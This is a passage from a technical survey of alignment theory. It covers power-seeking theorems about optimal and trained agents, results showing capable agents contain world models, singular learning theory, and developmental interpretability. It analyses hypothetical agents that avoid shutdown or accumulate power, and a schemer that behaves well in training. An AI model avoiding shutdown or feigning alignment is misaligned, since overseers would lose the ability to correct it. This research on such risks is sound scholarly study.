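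Wentworth also counts the coherence theorems as selection theorems, and his follow-up post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), adds that logical inductors could be viewed the same way. Reading the coherence arguments as claims about selection makes their weakness easier to see. A market that ruins every agent a trader can money-pump would not ruin Thornley's agent with incomplete preferences, because that agent never completes the losing trade. Wentworth thinks neither the assumptions nor the conclusions of the coherence theorems are quite right for real agents. He recommends checking theorems against real systems, and expects this to be most useful when a theorem fails.

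In an otherwise enthusiastic review of the post, the pseudonymous DragonGod doubts that "agent" is the right category. A language model trained only to predict text is a powerful product of selection, but it may not be an agent, so a theorem about agents might not apply to it. DragonGod would prefer theorems about anything an optimisation process produces. Such theorems would be better if anyone could prove them, but the best-developed results are still about agents.

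### Power and optimal policies

The most disputed of these results concern the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek power. Suppose an agent can go left, to a single outcome where it will stay forever, or right, where it can choose among *k* outcomes and stay in whichever it likes. Its rewards for the *k* + 1 outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and it cares only about its long-run reward. Each outcome is the best with probability 1/(*k* + 1), so going right is optimal with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). If going left means shutdown and going right keeps nine outcomes open, an optimal agent avoids shutdown with probability 9/10.

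*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a more general version. It models the world as a finite *Markov decision process*, which has finitely many states. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number. The *power* of a state is roughly the best reward the agent could get from there on, averaged over reward functions.

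Their result does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. When Turner and colleagues say something is true for "most" reward functions, they mean that if we start from any reward function and reassign its values to the states in every possible way, it is true for at least half of the resulting functions. For example, suppose an agent gives shutdown a reward of 10 and two other outcomes rewards of 5 and 0. This agent chooses shutdown, but shutdown is the best outcome in only two of the six ways to assign those rewards to the three outcomes.

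In this sense, they prove that agents maximising their average long-run reward tend not to settle in any given state if they could reach another and stay there. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. Seeking power is not optimal by definition, because it can be a detour. In one of their small environments, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, but when rewards are random, north-east is optimal two times in three.

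The theorem requires optimal behaviour in a finite, fully observed environment. The larger set of outcomes must also contain a copy of the smaller one, a symmetry that irregular randomness in the environment can break. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

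### Dropping optimality

Real agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker property. It applies to any rule that uses a parameter, such as a utility function, to make a choice. The rule is *retargetable* from shutdown to survival if, whenever a parameter leads to shutdown, we can rearrange its values so that the rule chooses survival instead. Suppose there are *n* ways to do this for each such parameter, and no two of them ever produce the same rearranged parameter. Then every parameter that leads to shutdown has *n* partners of its own that lead to survival, so for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the rearrangements of any parameter, the rule is at least as likely to choose survival as shutdown.

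With three outcomes, *n* is 2 and the fraction is 2/3, as it was for the optimal agent, but the agent's decision rule no longer has to be sensible. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also survives in four of the six assignments, because shutdown is the worst outcome in only two. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 survives for certain in two assignments and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. An agent that always chooses shutdown, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

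The result depends heavily on what the parameter assigns values to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If the parameter assigns rewards to first actions, four-fifths of the rearrangements favour a different action, so the player tends to die. If it assigns rewards to later outcomes, most rearrangements favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more of those outcomes. The same theorem therefore supports opposite predictions, much as in Bertrand's paradox the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how the chord is chosen. Turner and Tadepalli reply that algorithms we can retarget only toward different actions, and not toward different outcomes, are less concerning but also less useful.

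Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will be easier to retarget over outcomes. DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari games, never gets out of the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms cannot affect what it learns. A better explorer that reaches three more rooms will find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. On this view, current agents have been safe partly because they are incompetent. Turner and Tadepalli also think that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, but they acknowledge that this is speculative, and the theorem does not prove it.

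### Goals that fit the training data

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind tried to fill this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and call these the *training-compatible goal set*. For the agent that learned to go right in a game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the edge.

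Suppose the trained agent meets a new situation where it can accept shutdown or do something else, and from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training. The training data then don't constrain the rewards of the states it can reach. If a training-compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward of shutdown with that of another reachable state gives a new goal that fits the training data just as well. The new goal favours avoiding shutdown, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. If *n* states allow this swap, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

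A more patient agent has a larger *n*, and so more reasons to stay on. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent, a state where the agent can remain forever counts towards *n* if it is at most 22 steps away. At 1 per cent, the limit is 459 steps.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the environment is finite, the agent is patient, and the new situation is cut off from everything in training. They also assume that no reward is negative. Without this assumption, an agent could lose a point for every step it keeps running, and it might then prefer to be shut down. Finally, they assume that the agent learns a goal and that training selects this goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely.

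The last assumption is the weakest. It is the principle of indifference again, and networks' ability to generalise shows how badly that principle can mislead us about training. The proof also treats the reward of each unvisited state as a separate number that we can swap freely, but a network would more plausibly learn a goal in terms of features that many states share. If developers had trained it in a thousand settings to stop when someone presses a red button, it might well stop in a new setting too. The fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) would be the same with or without this training, because the training included none of the new states.

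### Critics and replies

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained criticism of these results. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. The theorems certainly don't establish the case for catastrophe on their own. An agent that prefers staying on under most reassignments of its rewards need not try to take power from anyone, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

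J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* grants the assumption that an agent's desires are randomly selected, and uses decision theory to work out which choices such an agent would tend to make. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, since a coin toss between two outcomes, for example, is never better than the more valuable of the two. He also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later. He does not find a general bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself, and he concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. The bias towards having more choices later is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, so they and Gallow disagree mostly about how much follows from it.

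Turner himself now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. He prefers the result about retargetable rules because it at least might apply to real training. A footnote to that result also cites his argument that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. The first paper had already noted that some reassignments of reward may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But it argued that good intentions may not be enough, because it could be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

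*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a more careful defence. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that this may not let us predict much about future agents. One reason is that we often cannot say which option gives more power until we know what the agent wants. For example, a deal that brings money but loses allies helps an agent that can buy what it wants, but hurts one that needs cooperation. The paper argues that predictions become more reliable if agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This seems right, since control over nearly everything is useful for nearly any goal.

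So the theorems show that an ordinary goal can be enough to make a machine resist shutdown, contrary to the view that only a human-like instinct could. But they don't give the probability that a trained network will resist, because every fraction in them comes from counting rearrangements, and training need not make these equally likely.

### What a capable agent must know

A second family of theorems concerns what agents know, and does not need a distribution over goals. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, though Wentworth thought their theorem had a major flaw. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove a similar result about agents that keep doing well when their environment changes.

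Suppose an agent uses a barometer every morning to decide whether to take an umbrella. As long as nothing changes, it only needs to know that low readings correlate with rain. But if someone jams the barometer at its lowest reading, an agent that knows only the correlation will take the umbrella every day. To keep doing well, it has to know that the reading is a sign of rain and that jamming the needle stops it from indicating the weather.

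Richens and Everitt show that we could work out the agent's causal model from its choices. If an umbrella is worth 1 on a wet day, −1 on a dry one, and 0 if left at home, an agent with no barometer should take it whenever the chance of rain is above one half. Suppose we add a machine that makes it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If *p* is the normal chance of rain, the new chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. We raise *q* until the agent starts taking the umbrella. If it switches at *q* = 3/8, it is acting as though *p* were 0.2, since 3/8 + 5/8 × 0.2 = 1/2.

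Repeating this for changes to other variables reveals which variables affect which others. If an agent chooses optimally under every such change, its choices determine the true causal model of everything that affects its payoff, for almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions. An agent's *regret* is how much less payoff it gets than the best possible policy would. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret. The converse also holds, because an agent with the right causal model can work out what to do after any of these changes.

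The theorem assumes that the agent's decision affects its payoff but none of the other variables that matter to it. Taking an umbrella, for example, doesn't change the weather. Most interesting actions do affect some of those variables, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to such cases.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, David Abel and colleagues start from an agent whose actions do change its environment. They replace the many changes in the environment with many goals. The environment is again a finite, fully observed Markov decision process, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* stages, such as "reach this state, then take that action", and it can include alternatives. The agent must achieve every such goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the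 highest possible one. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability *p* in the environment, with

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a green light with an unknown probability *p*. We give the agent the goal of either pressing the red button and then getting at most *r* green lights in *N* pulls, or pressing the blue button and then getting more than *r*. The button it presses shows which result it acts as though it expects. When *r* is 0 it should usually press blue, and when *r* is *N* it must press red.

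Let $r^*$ be the lowest *r* at which the agent presses red, and let *X* be the number of green lights. Since the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, pressing red at $r^*$ implies that $P(X \le r^*)$ is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Pressing blue at $r^* - 1$ implies the same lower bound for $P(X \ge r^*)$. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, $r^*$ is therefore within $\sqrt{Np(1-p)/(1-\delta)}$ of the average, *Np*. Each pull uses two stages of the goal and pressing the button uses one, so *n* = 2*N* + 1, and dividing by *N* gives the bound for $\hat p = r^*/N$.

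If *p* is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and the goal allows 100 pulls, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the truth. With 10,000 pulls, it is within about 0.005. No such bound holds for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because it needs to know only which of two levers is more likely to turn on the light, not how likely either is.

An agent with only one goal doesn't need to reveal much either. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a fixed policy chooses one action in each state, which carries at most about 46 bits of information, but the table of transition probabilities has 1,900 free entries. This is why the theorem needs so many goals. Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair, who have worked on agent foundations, published an information-theoretic analysis of the single-reward case in 2026.

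Two more papers extend these results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment and agents that act partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) uses Wentworth's term for its own theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that someone with unlimited access to its choices could reconstruct its environment from them. It doesn't show where in a network the model is, or that the network uses it to choose actions. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly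 containing one. Finding a world model inside a network requires evidence about the network's internal activity, such as the belief states that researchers have found in transformers.

A harder problem is whether any real network meets the premise. The theorem uses the worst case over all goals up to a given length, so if an agent always fails at even one achievable goal, δ is 1 and the bound is infinite. In tests on agents trained in small random environments, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model when the agents failed completely at some goals, provided that the average failure rate was low. This is encouraging, but they knew the true probabilities in those environments and could pose any goal. Training a large network rewards success on a limited set of tasks, and the theorem doesn't imply that the network will succeed on the rest. Nobody seems to have measured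 a large language model's failure rate on long composite goals in a way that would let us apply the bound.

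## Loss landscapes and singular learning theory

Many settings of a network's weights can be equally good, and the selection theorems don't determine which one training will find. Singular learning theory (SLT) is an attempt to answer this question from the geometry of the loss. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed it over about twenty years as a branch of Bayesian statistics. More recently, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and his collaborators began applying it to neural networks, and then to alignment.

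The *loss landscape* is the loss seen as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. Each setting is a location, and the loss is the height there. We can picture this surface for two weights but not for a hundred million. Even then, we can ask how wide a valley is and whether its floor is flat.

### Why counting weights fails

Statisticians often measure a model's complexity by its number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two and a ninth-degree polynomial has ten, so the polynomial needs more data before we should trust it. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, adds a penalty of ½ log *n* for each parameter, where *n* is the number of data points and the logarithm is natural. This rule should favour almost any smaller model over a network with a hundred million weights. Yet such networks generalise well, and engineers can often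 delete most of their weights with little effect on performance.

The rule assumes that the model is *regular*, which means that different parameter values always give different predictions, and that every small change to the parameters changes the predictions in proportion (formally, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere). A straight line is regular, because a new slope or intercept always gives a new line. A model that fails either condition is *singular*, and neural networks are singular. For example, if we double the weight going into a ReLU unit and halve the weight coming out, the network computes the same function.

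The amount of redundancy differs from one part of the landscape to another, as Murfet explains in the podcast interview AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. We therefore can't account for all of it by subtracting a fixed number from the count of weights. Suppose a model with two weights computes $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, and the right answer is always 0. The model is perfect if either weight is 0, so its best settings form two lines that cross. On either line, away from the crossing, we can change one weight freely but must hold the other at 0. At the crossing we can change either weight, though not both at once, so the data constrain the weights less there.

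### Measuring the volume of good settings

SLT replaces the parameter count with a number that describes how fast good settings run out as we become more demanding. Take a solution $w^*$ at the bottom of a valley, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at $w^*$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), written λ, as the exponent in

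$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

as ε shrinks to 0. Here *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. When *m* is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is simply proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Watanabe had already defined the same quantity for the whole landscape, and the local version applies it to a single valley.

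In the simplest case, there is one weight and the excess loss is $w^2$. The settings within the tolerance lie between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is $w^4$, the loss is flatter near its minimum, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and λ is 1/4. With two weights and an excess loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings within the tolerance form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so λ is 1.

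The model $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$ has an excess loss proportional to $w_1^2 w_2^2$. Suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1, and a setting is good enough if $|w_1 w_2| < \sqrt\varepsilon$. When $|w_1|$ is below $\sqrt\varepsilon$, any $w_2$ works. For larger $|w_1|$, $|w_2|$ must be below $\sqrt\varepsilon/|w_1|$. These regions have a total area of $4\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1 + \tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon))$, so λ is 1/2 and *m* is 2.

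| Excess loss | Volume within ε | λ | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}(1 + \tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon))$ | 1/2 | 1.32 | 0.22 |

The last two models have the same number of weights, but about 5.6 per cent of the square meets the stricter tolerance for the last model, compared with less than 0.01 per cent for the other. The last model has the same λ as a regular model with only one weight.

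In a regular model with *d* parameters, λ is always *d*/2, so the old rule is a special case of the new one. Murfet's shorthand is that λ is half the number of squares in the loss. If a network has ten weights and its excess loss near a solution is a sum of eight squares, two of the weights are free and λ is 4. λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the remaining settings when we halve an already small tolerance, because halving it shrinks their volume by a factor of $2^\lambda$. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that we don't have to specify its weights very precisely.

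Earlier researchers tried to measure complexity by how flat a valley is, usually from the curvature at the bottom. This gives inconsistent results for networks, because doubling one weight and halving another can change the curvature without changing the function. Lau and colleagues prove that λ avoids this problem, because a smooth, reversible change of coordinates stretches or squeezes small volumes by a bounded factor, which changes *c* but not the exponent λ.

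### Choosing between two solutions

The reason to care about λ is that it helps determine what a Bayesian learner believes. Such a learner starts with a prior probability density φ over the weights. After seeing *n* examples, it multiplies the density at each setting *w* by $\exp(-nL_n(w))$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. (The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, which is also what developers usually minimise when they train a language model.) The total for a region of the landscape is

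$$Z_n = \int \exp(-nL_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

and the learner's probability for each region is proportional to its $Z_n$. The *free energy* is $F_n = -\log Z_n$, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

We can see roughly what $F_n$ must be without the full proof. Within a valley, settings whose excess loss is below 1/*n* keep most of their density, while the density of much worse settings falls to almost nothing. So $Z_n$ is roughly $\exp(-nL)$, for the loss *L* at the bottom, times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$ if we ignore the multiplicity. Taking logarithms gives

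$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. The exact result also has a $\log\log n$ term and an error that stays bounded as *n* grows.

Suppose a network has two possible solutions. A has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 2, and B has a loss of 0.090 and a λ of 10. Then

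$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx (10-2)\log n - (0.100-0.090)\,n = 8\log n - 0.01\,n.$$

The learner prefers A while this is positive, which is when *n*/log *n* is below 800. After 1,000 examples, the free energies are about 114 for A and 159 for B, so the learner is almost certain of A. The free energies are equal at about 7,100 examples. After 10,000, they are about 1,018 and 992, and the learner is almost certain of B. Watanabe's theory therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner can switch fairly abruptly from one kind of solution to another. The terms we left out could move the switch, but not enormously here. It would come at about 6,000 examples if they favoured B by 10 units, or 8,200 if they favoured A by the same amount.

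If A is a shortcut and B is what the developers wanted, a learner with 5,000 examples would settle on the shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raised this danger for alignment. They add that engineers often prune a finished network or round its weights to run it on a phone or a robot. This also trades accuracy for simplicity, so it could bring the shortcut back.

When the learner switches depends heavily on how often the training data distinguish the two solutions. If examples that distinguish them were ten times rarer, the gap in loss would fall to 0.001, and the learner would keep the shortcut for about 91,000 examples. If they were ten times more common, it would switch after about 500. This fits what happened when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small fraction of their training episodes.

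More data would not help against a shortcut with the same loss as the intended solution, such as a schemer that behaves perfectly in training. When the losses are equal, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are proportional to *n* raised to the difference in λ, so they grow with every example. The formula doesn't determine whether the schemer or the honest network has the lower λ. But it replaces the count of bits in the argument about schemers with λ, which researchers can try to measure.

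### Description length and program length

We can also read the free energy as the length of a message. Suppose we send someone the right answers to all *n* examples by sending a network's weights, followed by the corrections needed to recover the answers from its predictions. The corrections take *nL* units of information. The weights need only enough precision to keep the excess loss below about 1/*n*, and specifying weights that good takes about λ log *n* units. At 7,100 examples, the weights take 26 bits for solution A and 128 bits for solution B, but B's corrections are 102 bits shorter. The two messages are therefore equally long, and this is the point where the learner switches from A to B.

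Einar Urdshals, Murfet and colleagues made this exact in a 2025 paper on compressibility. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026), their theorem compares a two-part message of this kind with a code built from the true distribution of the data. If the model can represent that distribution exactly, the two-part message can be made only λ log *n* longer, apart from the smaller multiplicity term and a bounded error.

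Troiani and Murfet go on to relate λ to the length of programs. They start from AIXI's prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. The *Solomonoff distribution M* gives a string of data the combined weight of all the programs whose output begins with it, so −log *M* is small when the data have a short program or many fairly short ones. They prove that for *n* independent examples and any model that meets certain conditions,

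$$-\log M \le nL + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term}.$$

The proof constructs a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner. It uses random bits to choose a region of the weights, with probabilities given by the prior. It then outputs one example drawn from the model at the centre of that region, chooses a smaller region inside the first, outputs another example, and so on. The regions shrink fast enough that the *t*-th example adds an error of at most $1/t^2$, so the errors sum to less than $\pi^2/6$ however long the program runs. The probability that the program outputs a given string is therefore within a factor of 5.2 of the Bayesian $Z_n$, and *M* must be at least that probability times a fixed constant.

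The theorem links the prior of an ideal agent to the geometry of a network, but it gives only an upper bound. The data may have a much shorter program unrelated to the network. The bounded term also includes the length of the program that describes the model, which depends on the choice of universal machine, just as AIXI's prior does. So the theorem doesn't show that a network with a low λ has learned a function with a short program.

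### Estimating λ for a trained network

Nobody can calculate $V(\varepsilon)$ directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights near a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises.

1. Train the network, and record its weights $w^*$ and its loss $L_n(w^*)$.
2. Define a probability distribution over nearby weights, proportional to $\exp\!\big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\big)$, with β set to 1/log *n*. The first term favours weights with a low loss. The second acts as a spring that pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, and γ sets its strength.
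3. Sample from this distribution with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. Each step is an ordinary gradient step on a random batch of data, plus the pull of the spring and a little random noise.
4. Discard the early steps, until the loss stops rising, and average the loss over the remaining ones.
5. Calculate $\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss} - L_n(w^*)\big)$.

With a million examples, *nβ* is about 72,000. If the trained network's loss is 0.100 and the average loss during sampling is 0.101, the estimate is about 72,000 × 0.001, or 72.

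This gives the right answer in the simple cases, if we ignore the spring. When the excess loss is $w^2$, its average under the distribution is $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. When the excess loss is $w^4$, the average is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4. Making the valley steeper doesn't change either result, because the weights then stay closer to the minimum.

The estimate depends on the sampler's step size and the strength of the spring. If the steps are too small, the sampler explores too little and the estimate is too low; if they are too large, the estimate is too high or the sampler diverges. A spring that is too strong hides the shape of the loss, while one that is too weak can let the sampler move to a region of lower loss and return a negative λ. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports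 having to tune these settings to get stable estimates. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that confining the sampler with a spring gives the same λ as the definition, which uses a ball around the solution.

The best evidence that the estimator works comes from *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by one matrix after another with no relu or similar step between. The product is itself a matrix, so these networks can compute only what a single matrix can, but their loss landscapes are highly singular. Estimates can be checked against the true learning coefficient because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for it in these networks. Lau and colleagues generated random networks of up to 100 million parameters, with between 54 and 100 runs at each of six sizes, and their estimates closely followed the formula. The estimates were equally good at solutions that gradient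 descent had found. The true λ tends to fall as these networks get deeper, even though every extra layer adds weights, so parameter counts can be misleading.

No such formula exists for most networks, so when Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could only compare estimates with one another. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated λ and improved accuracy on test images. In most runs the training loss reached zero, so it could not have been used to distinguish these networks. The pattern makes sense, but it would also appear if the estimates were all wrong by the same factor.

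### A network small enough to check

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the free-energy formula itself on a network with known solutions, each with a known loss and λ. A network uses *superposition* when it stores more features than it has dimensions. The network in this paper compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. For an input *x* with only one non-zero number, it computes $\mathrm{relu}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b)$, where *W* is a table with two rows and six columns and *b* is a list of six offsets, called biases.

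Each column of *W* represents one of the six features as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero at certain regular arrangements of these arrows. In the pentagon, five arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network ignores the sixth feature. In the hexagon, the network uses all six features. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5.

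Here λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters affects the loss. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating the whole hexagon does not change the loss, so 17 directions matter and λ is 17/2. In the pentagon, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and its bias are also free to vary, at least over some range, which leaves 14 directions and a λ of 7. Like solution A, the pentagon is less accurate but simpler, since its λ is lower.

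According to the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew ten datasets at each of a range of sizes, sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, and classified each sample by its shape. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples. This agreement is impressive for a formula that holds only as *n* goes to infinity. However, the losses and λs alone do not give 600, so the smaller terms matter at these sizes. Chen and colleagues also warn against reading much into any agreement below about 400 examples, where the shapes were hard to classify.

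### Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior

A serious objection to using singular learning theory in alignment is that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, while gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. In the AXRP interview, Murfet grants that there is no rigorous justification for applying results about Bayesian learning to gradient descent.

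The difference could greatly affect whether a learner ends up at solution A or B. A Bayesian learner moves from A to B after about 7,100 examples, however far apart the two are in the landscape. If a region of high loss separates them, a network already near A may stay there even with a million examples, while a network that starts near B may find it with only a thousand. The posterior depends on starting points only through the prior.

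Chen and colleagues also trained their toy network by stochastic gradient descent, mostly to see whether it visits the same solutions, and it did. The loss stayed for long periods at levels that matched the known arrangements and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. But they never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the switch they had confirmed for the posterior. They suggest it may happen with low probability at each step.

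They therefore propose only a one-way connection, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, whenever gradient descent moves from one kind of solution to another, a Bayesian learner would make the same move at some number of examples, but the Bayesian learner may also make moves that gradient descent does not. Most of the moves they observed fit the hypothesis, and the analysis was inconclusive for two. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite further support from transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first brought these networks close to a general solution with a lower estimated λ, and then to a memorising one with a higher λ.

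These results make it reasonable to expect a trade-off between accuracy and complexity in gradient descent too. But they don't provide a way to convert a number of examples, such as 7,100, into a number of training steps, and they don't show that training will reach the solution with the lowest free energy. The worked example therefore describes a possible alignment danger, but not how likely it is.

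Another difficulty would remain even if training were perfectly Bayesian. The theorems hold for a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity, but real networks have enormous numbers of weights and limited data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that in the worst case the formula might need a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of weights. He also points out that a small change to the loss can remove exact degeneracy. Suppose the excess loss is $w^4 + 0.0001\,w^2$ instead of $w^4$. For any tolerance much larger than $10^{-8}$, the valley still looks like $w^4$, with a λ of 1/4. Strictly, λ is 1/2, but detecting this would take far more than a hundred million examples.

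Vaintrob thinks this is the normal situation. One of his examples is a network that approximates a large matrix as the product of two narrower ones. In matrices from real networks, the *singular values*, which measure how much each independent component contributes, tend to shrink gradually, with no clear gap between large and negligible ones. Treating the small values as exactly zero to get a singular model then gives a free energy that is not even roughly right. He still values estimates of λ as measurements of how the loss responds to noise at a particular scale. This seems the right way to interpret an estimate for a large network. The estimate describes the landscape at the sampler's scale and can be informative even where the theorem about infinite data is not.

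### Whether λ explains generalisation

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) disputes a different claim, suggested in some popular introductions, that SLT explains why neural networks generalise. Skalse replies that λ measures how simple a function is for a particular model to represent, and the functions a model represents simply can be the wrong ones. The theory shows that a learner generalises well relative to the prior built into its design, and Skalse calls this "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand".

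His example was a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials. Lau and colleagues later gave a simpler one, in response to his criticism. Let $f_1$ be a simple function, such as copying the input, and let $f_2$ be a random lookup table. A model with a single weight *w* between 0 and 1 mixes them:

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x).$$

At *w* = 1 the model computes the simple function, and λ is 1/2. At *w* = 0 it computes the lookup table, and λ is 1/16 because the squared error nearby grows only as $w^{16}$. Measured by λ, the lookup table is therefore much simpler than the simple function. If the mean squared difference between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is 1, about 56 per cent of weights give the lookup table to within an error of 0.0001, compared with about 0.13 per cent for the simple function.

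Murfet accepted most of this in the comments. He separated the question of how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise from the question of why neural networks in particular do generalise on the data people train them on. He thinks SLT comes close to resolving the first, since λ can be far smaller than half the number of parameters. The second is still open. SLT reduces part of it to the question of why networks have a low λ on natural data, and Murfet knew of no deep reason why they should. He also agreed that some writing about SLT had misled readers on this.

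Skalse called his polynomial example pathological and thought that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he argued that this is an extra assumption about networks that doesn't follow from the theorems. Lau and colleagues suggest why it might hold. In the model with one weight, *w* only selects between two predefined functions, while the weights of a real network work more like source code, because they define the procedure that the network carries out. If so, λ might track program length, but Lau and colleagues offer this only as a direction for research.

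The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to study next. Skalse would study the map from weights to functions directly, by asking which functions a network computes for a large share of its possible weights. Murfet thinks the value of SLT for now is in understanding how structure emerges in a network and why it sometimes changes abruptly, and Skalse also expects SLT to be useful for this.

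## How structure forms during training

*Developmental interpretability* is based on the hope that singular learning theory (SLT) can explain how structure emerges in a network. Its founding document, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, appeared in July 2023, after the first summit of SLT and alignment researchers, and the research organisation Timaeus took up the programme. Most interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a finished network do. Developmental interpretability aims to follow the network through training and explain each part as it forms.

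### The hypothesis and how it could fail

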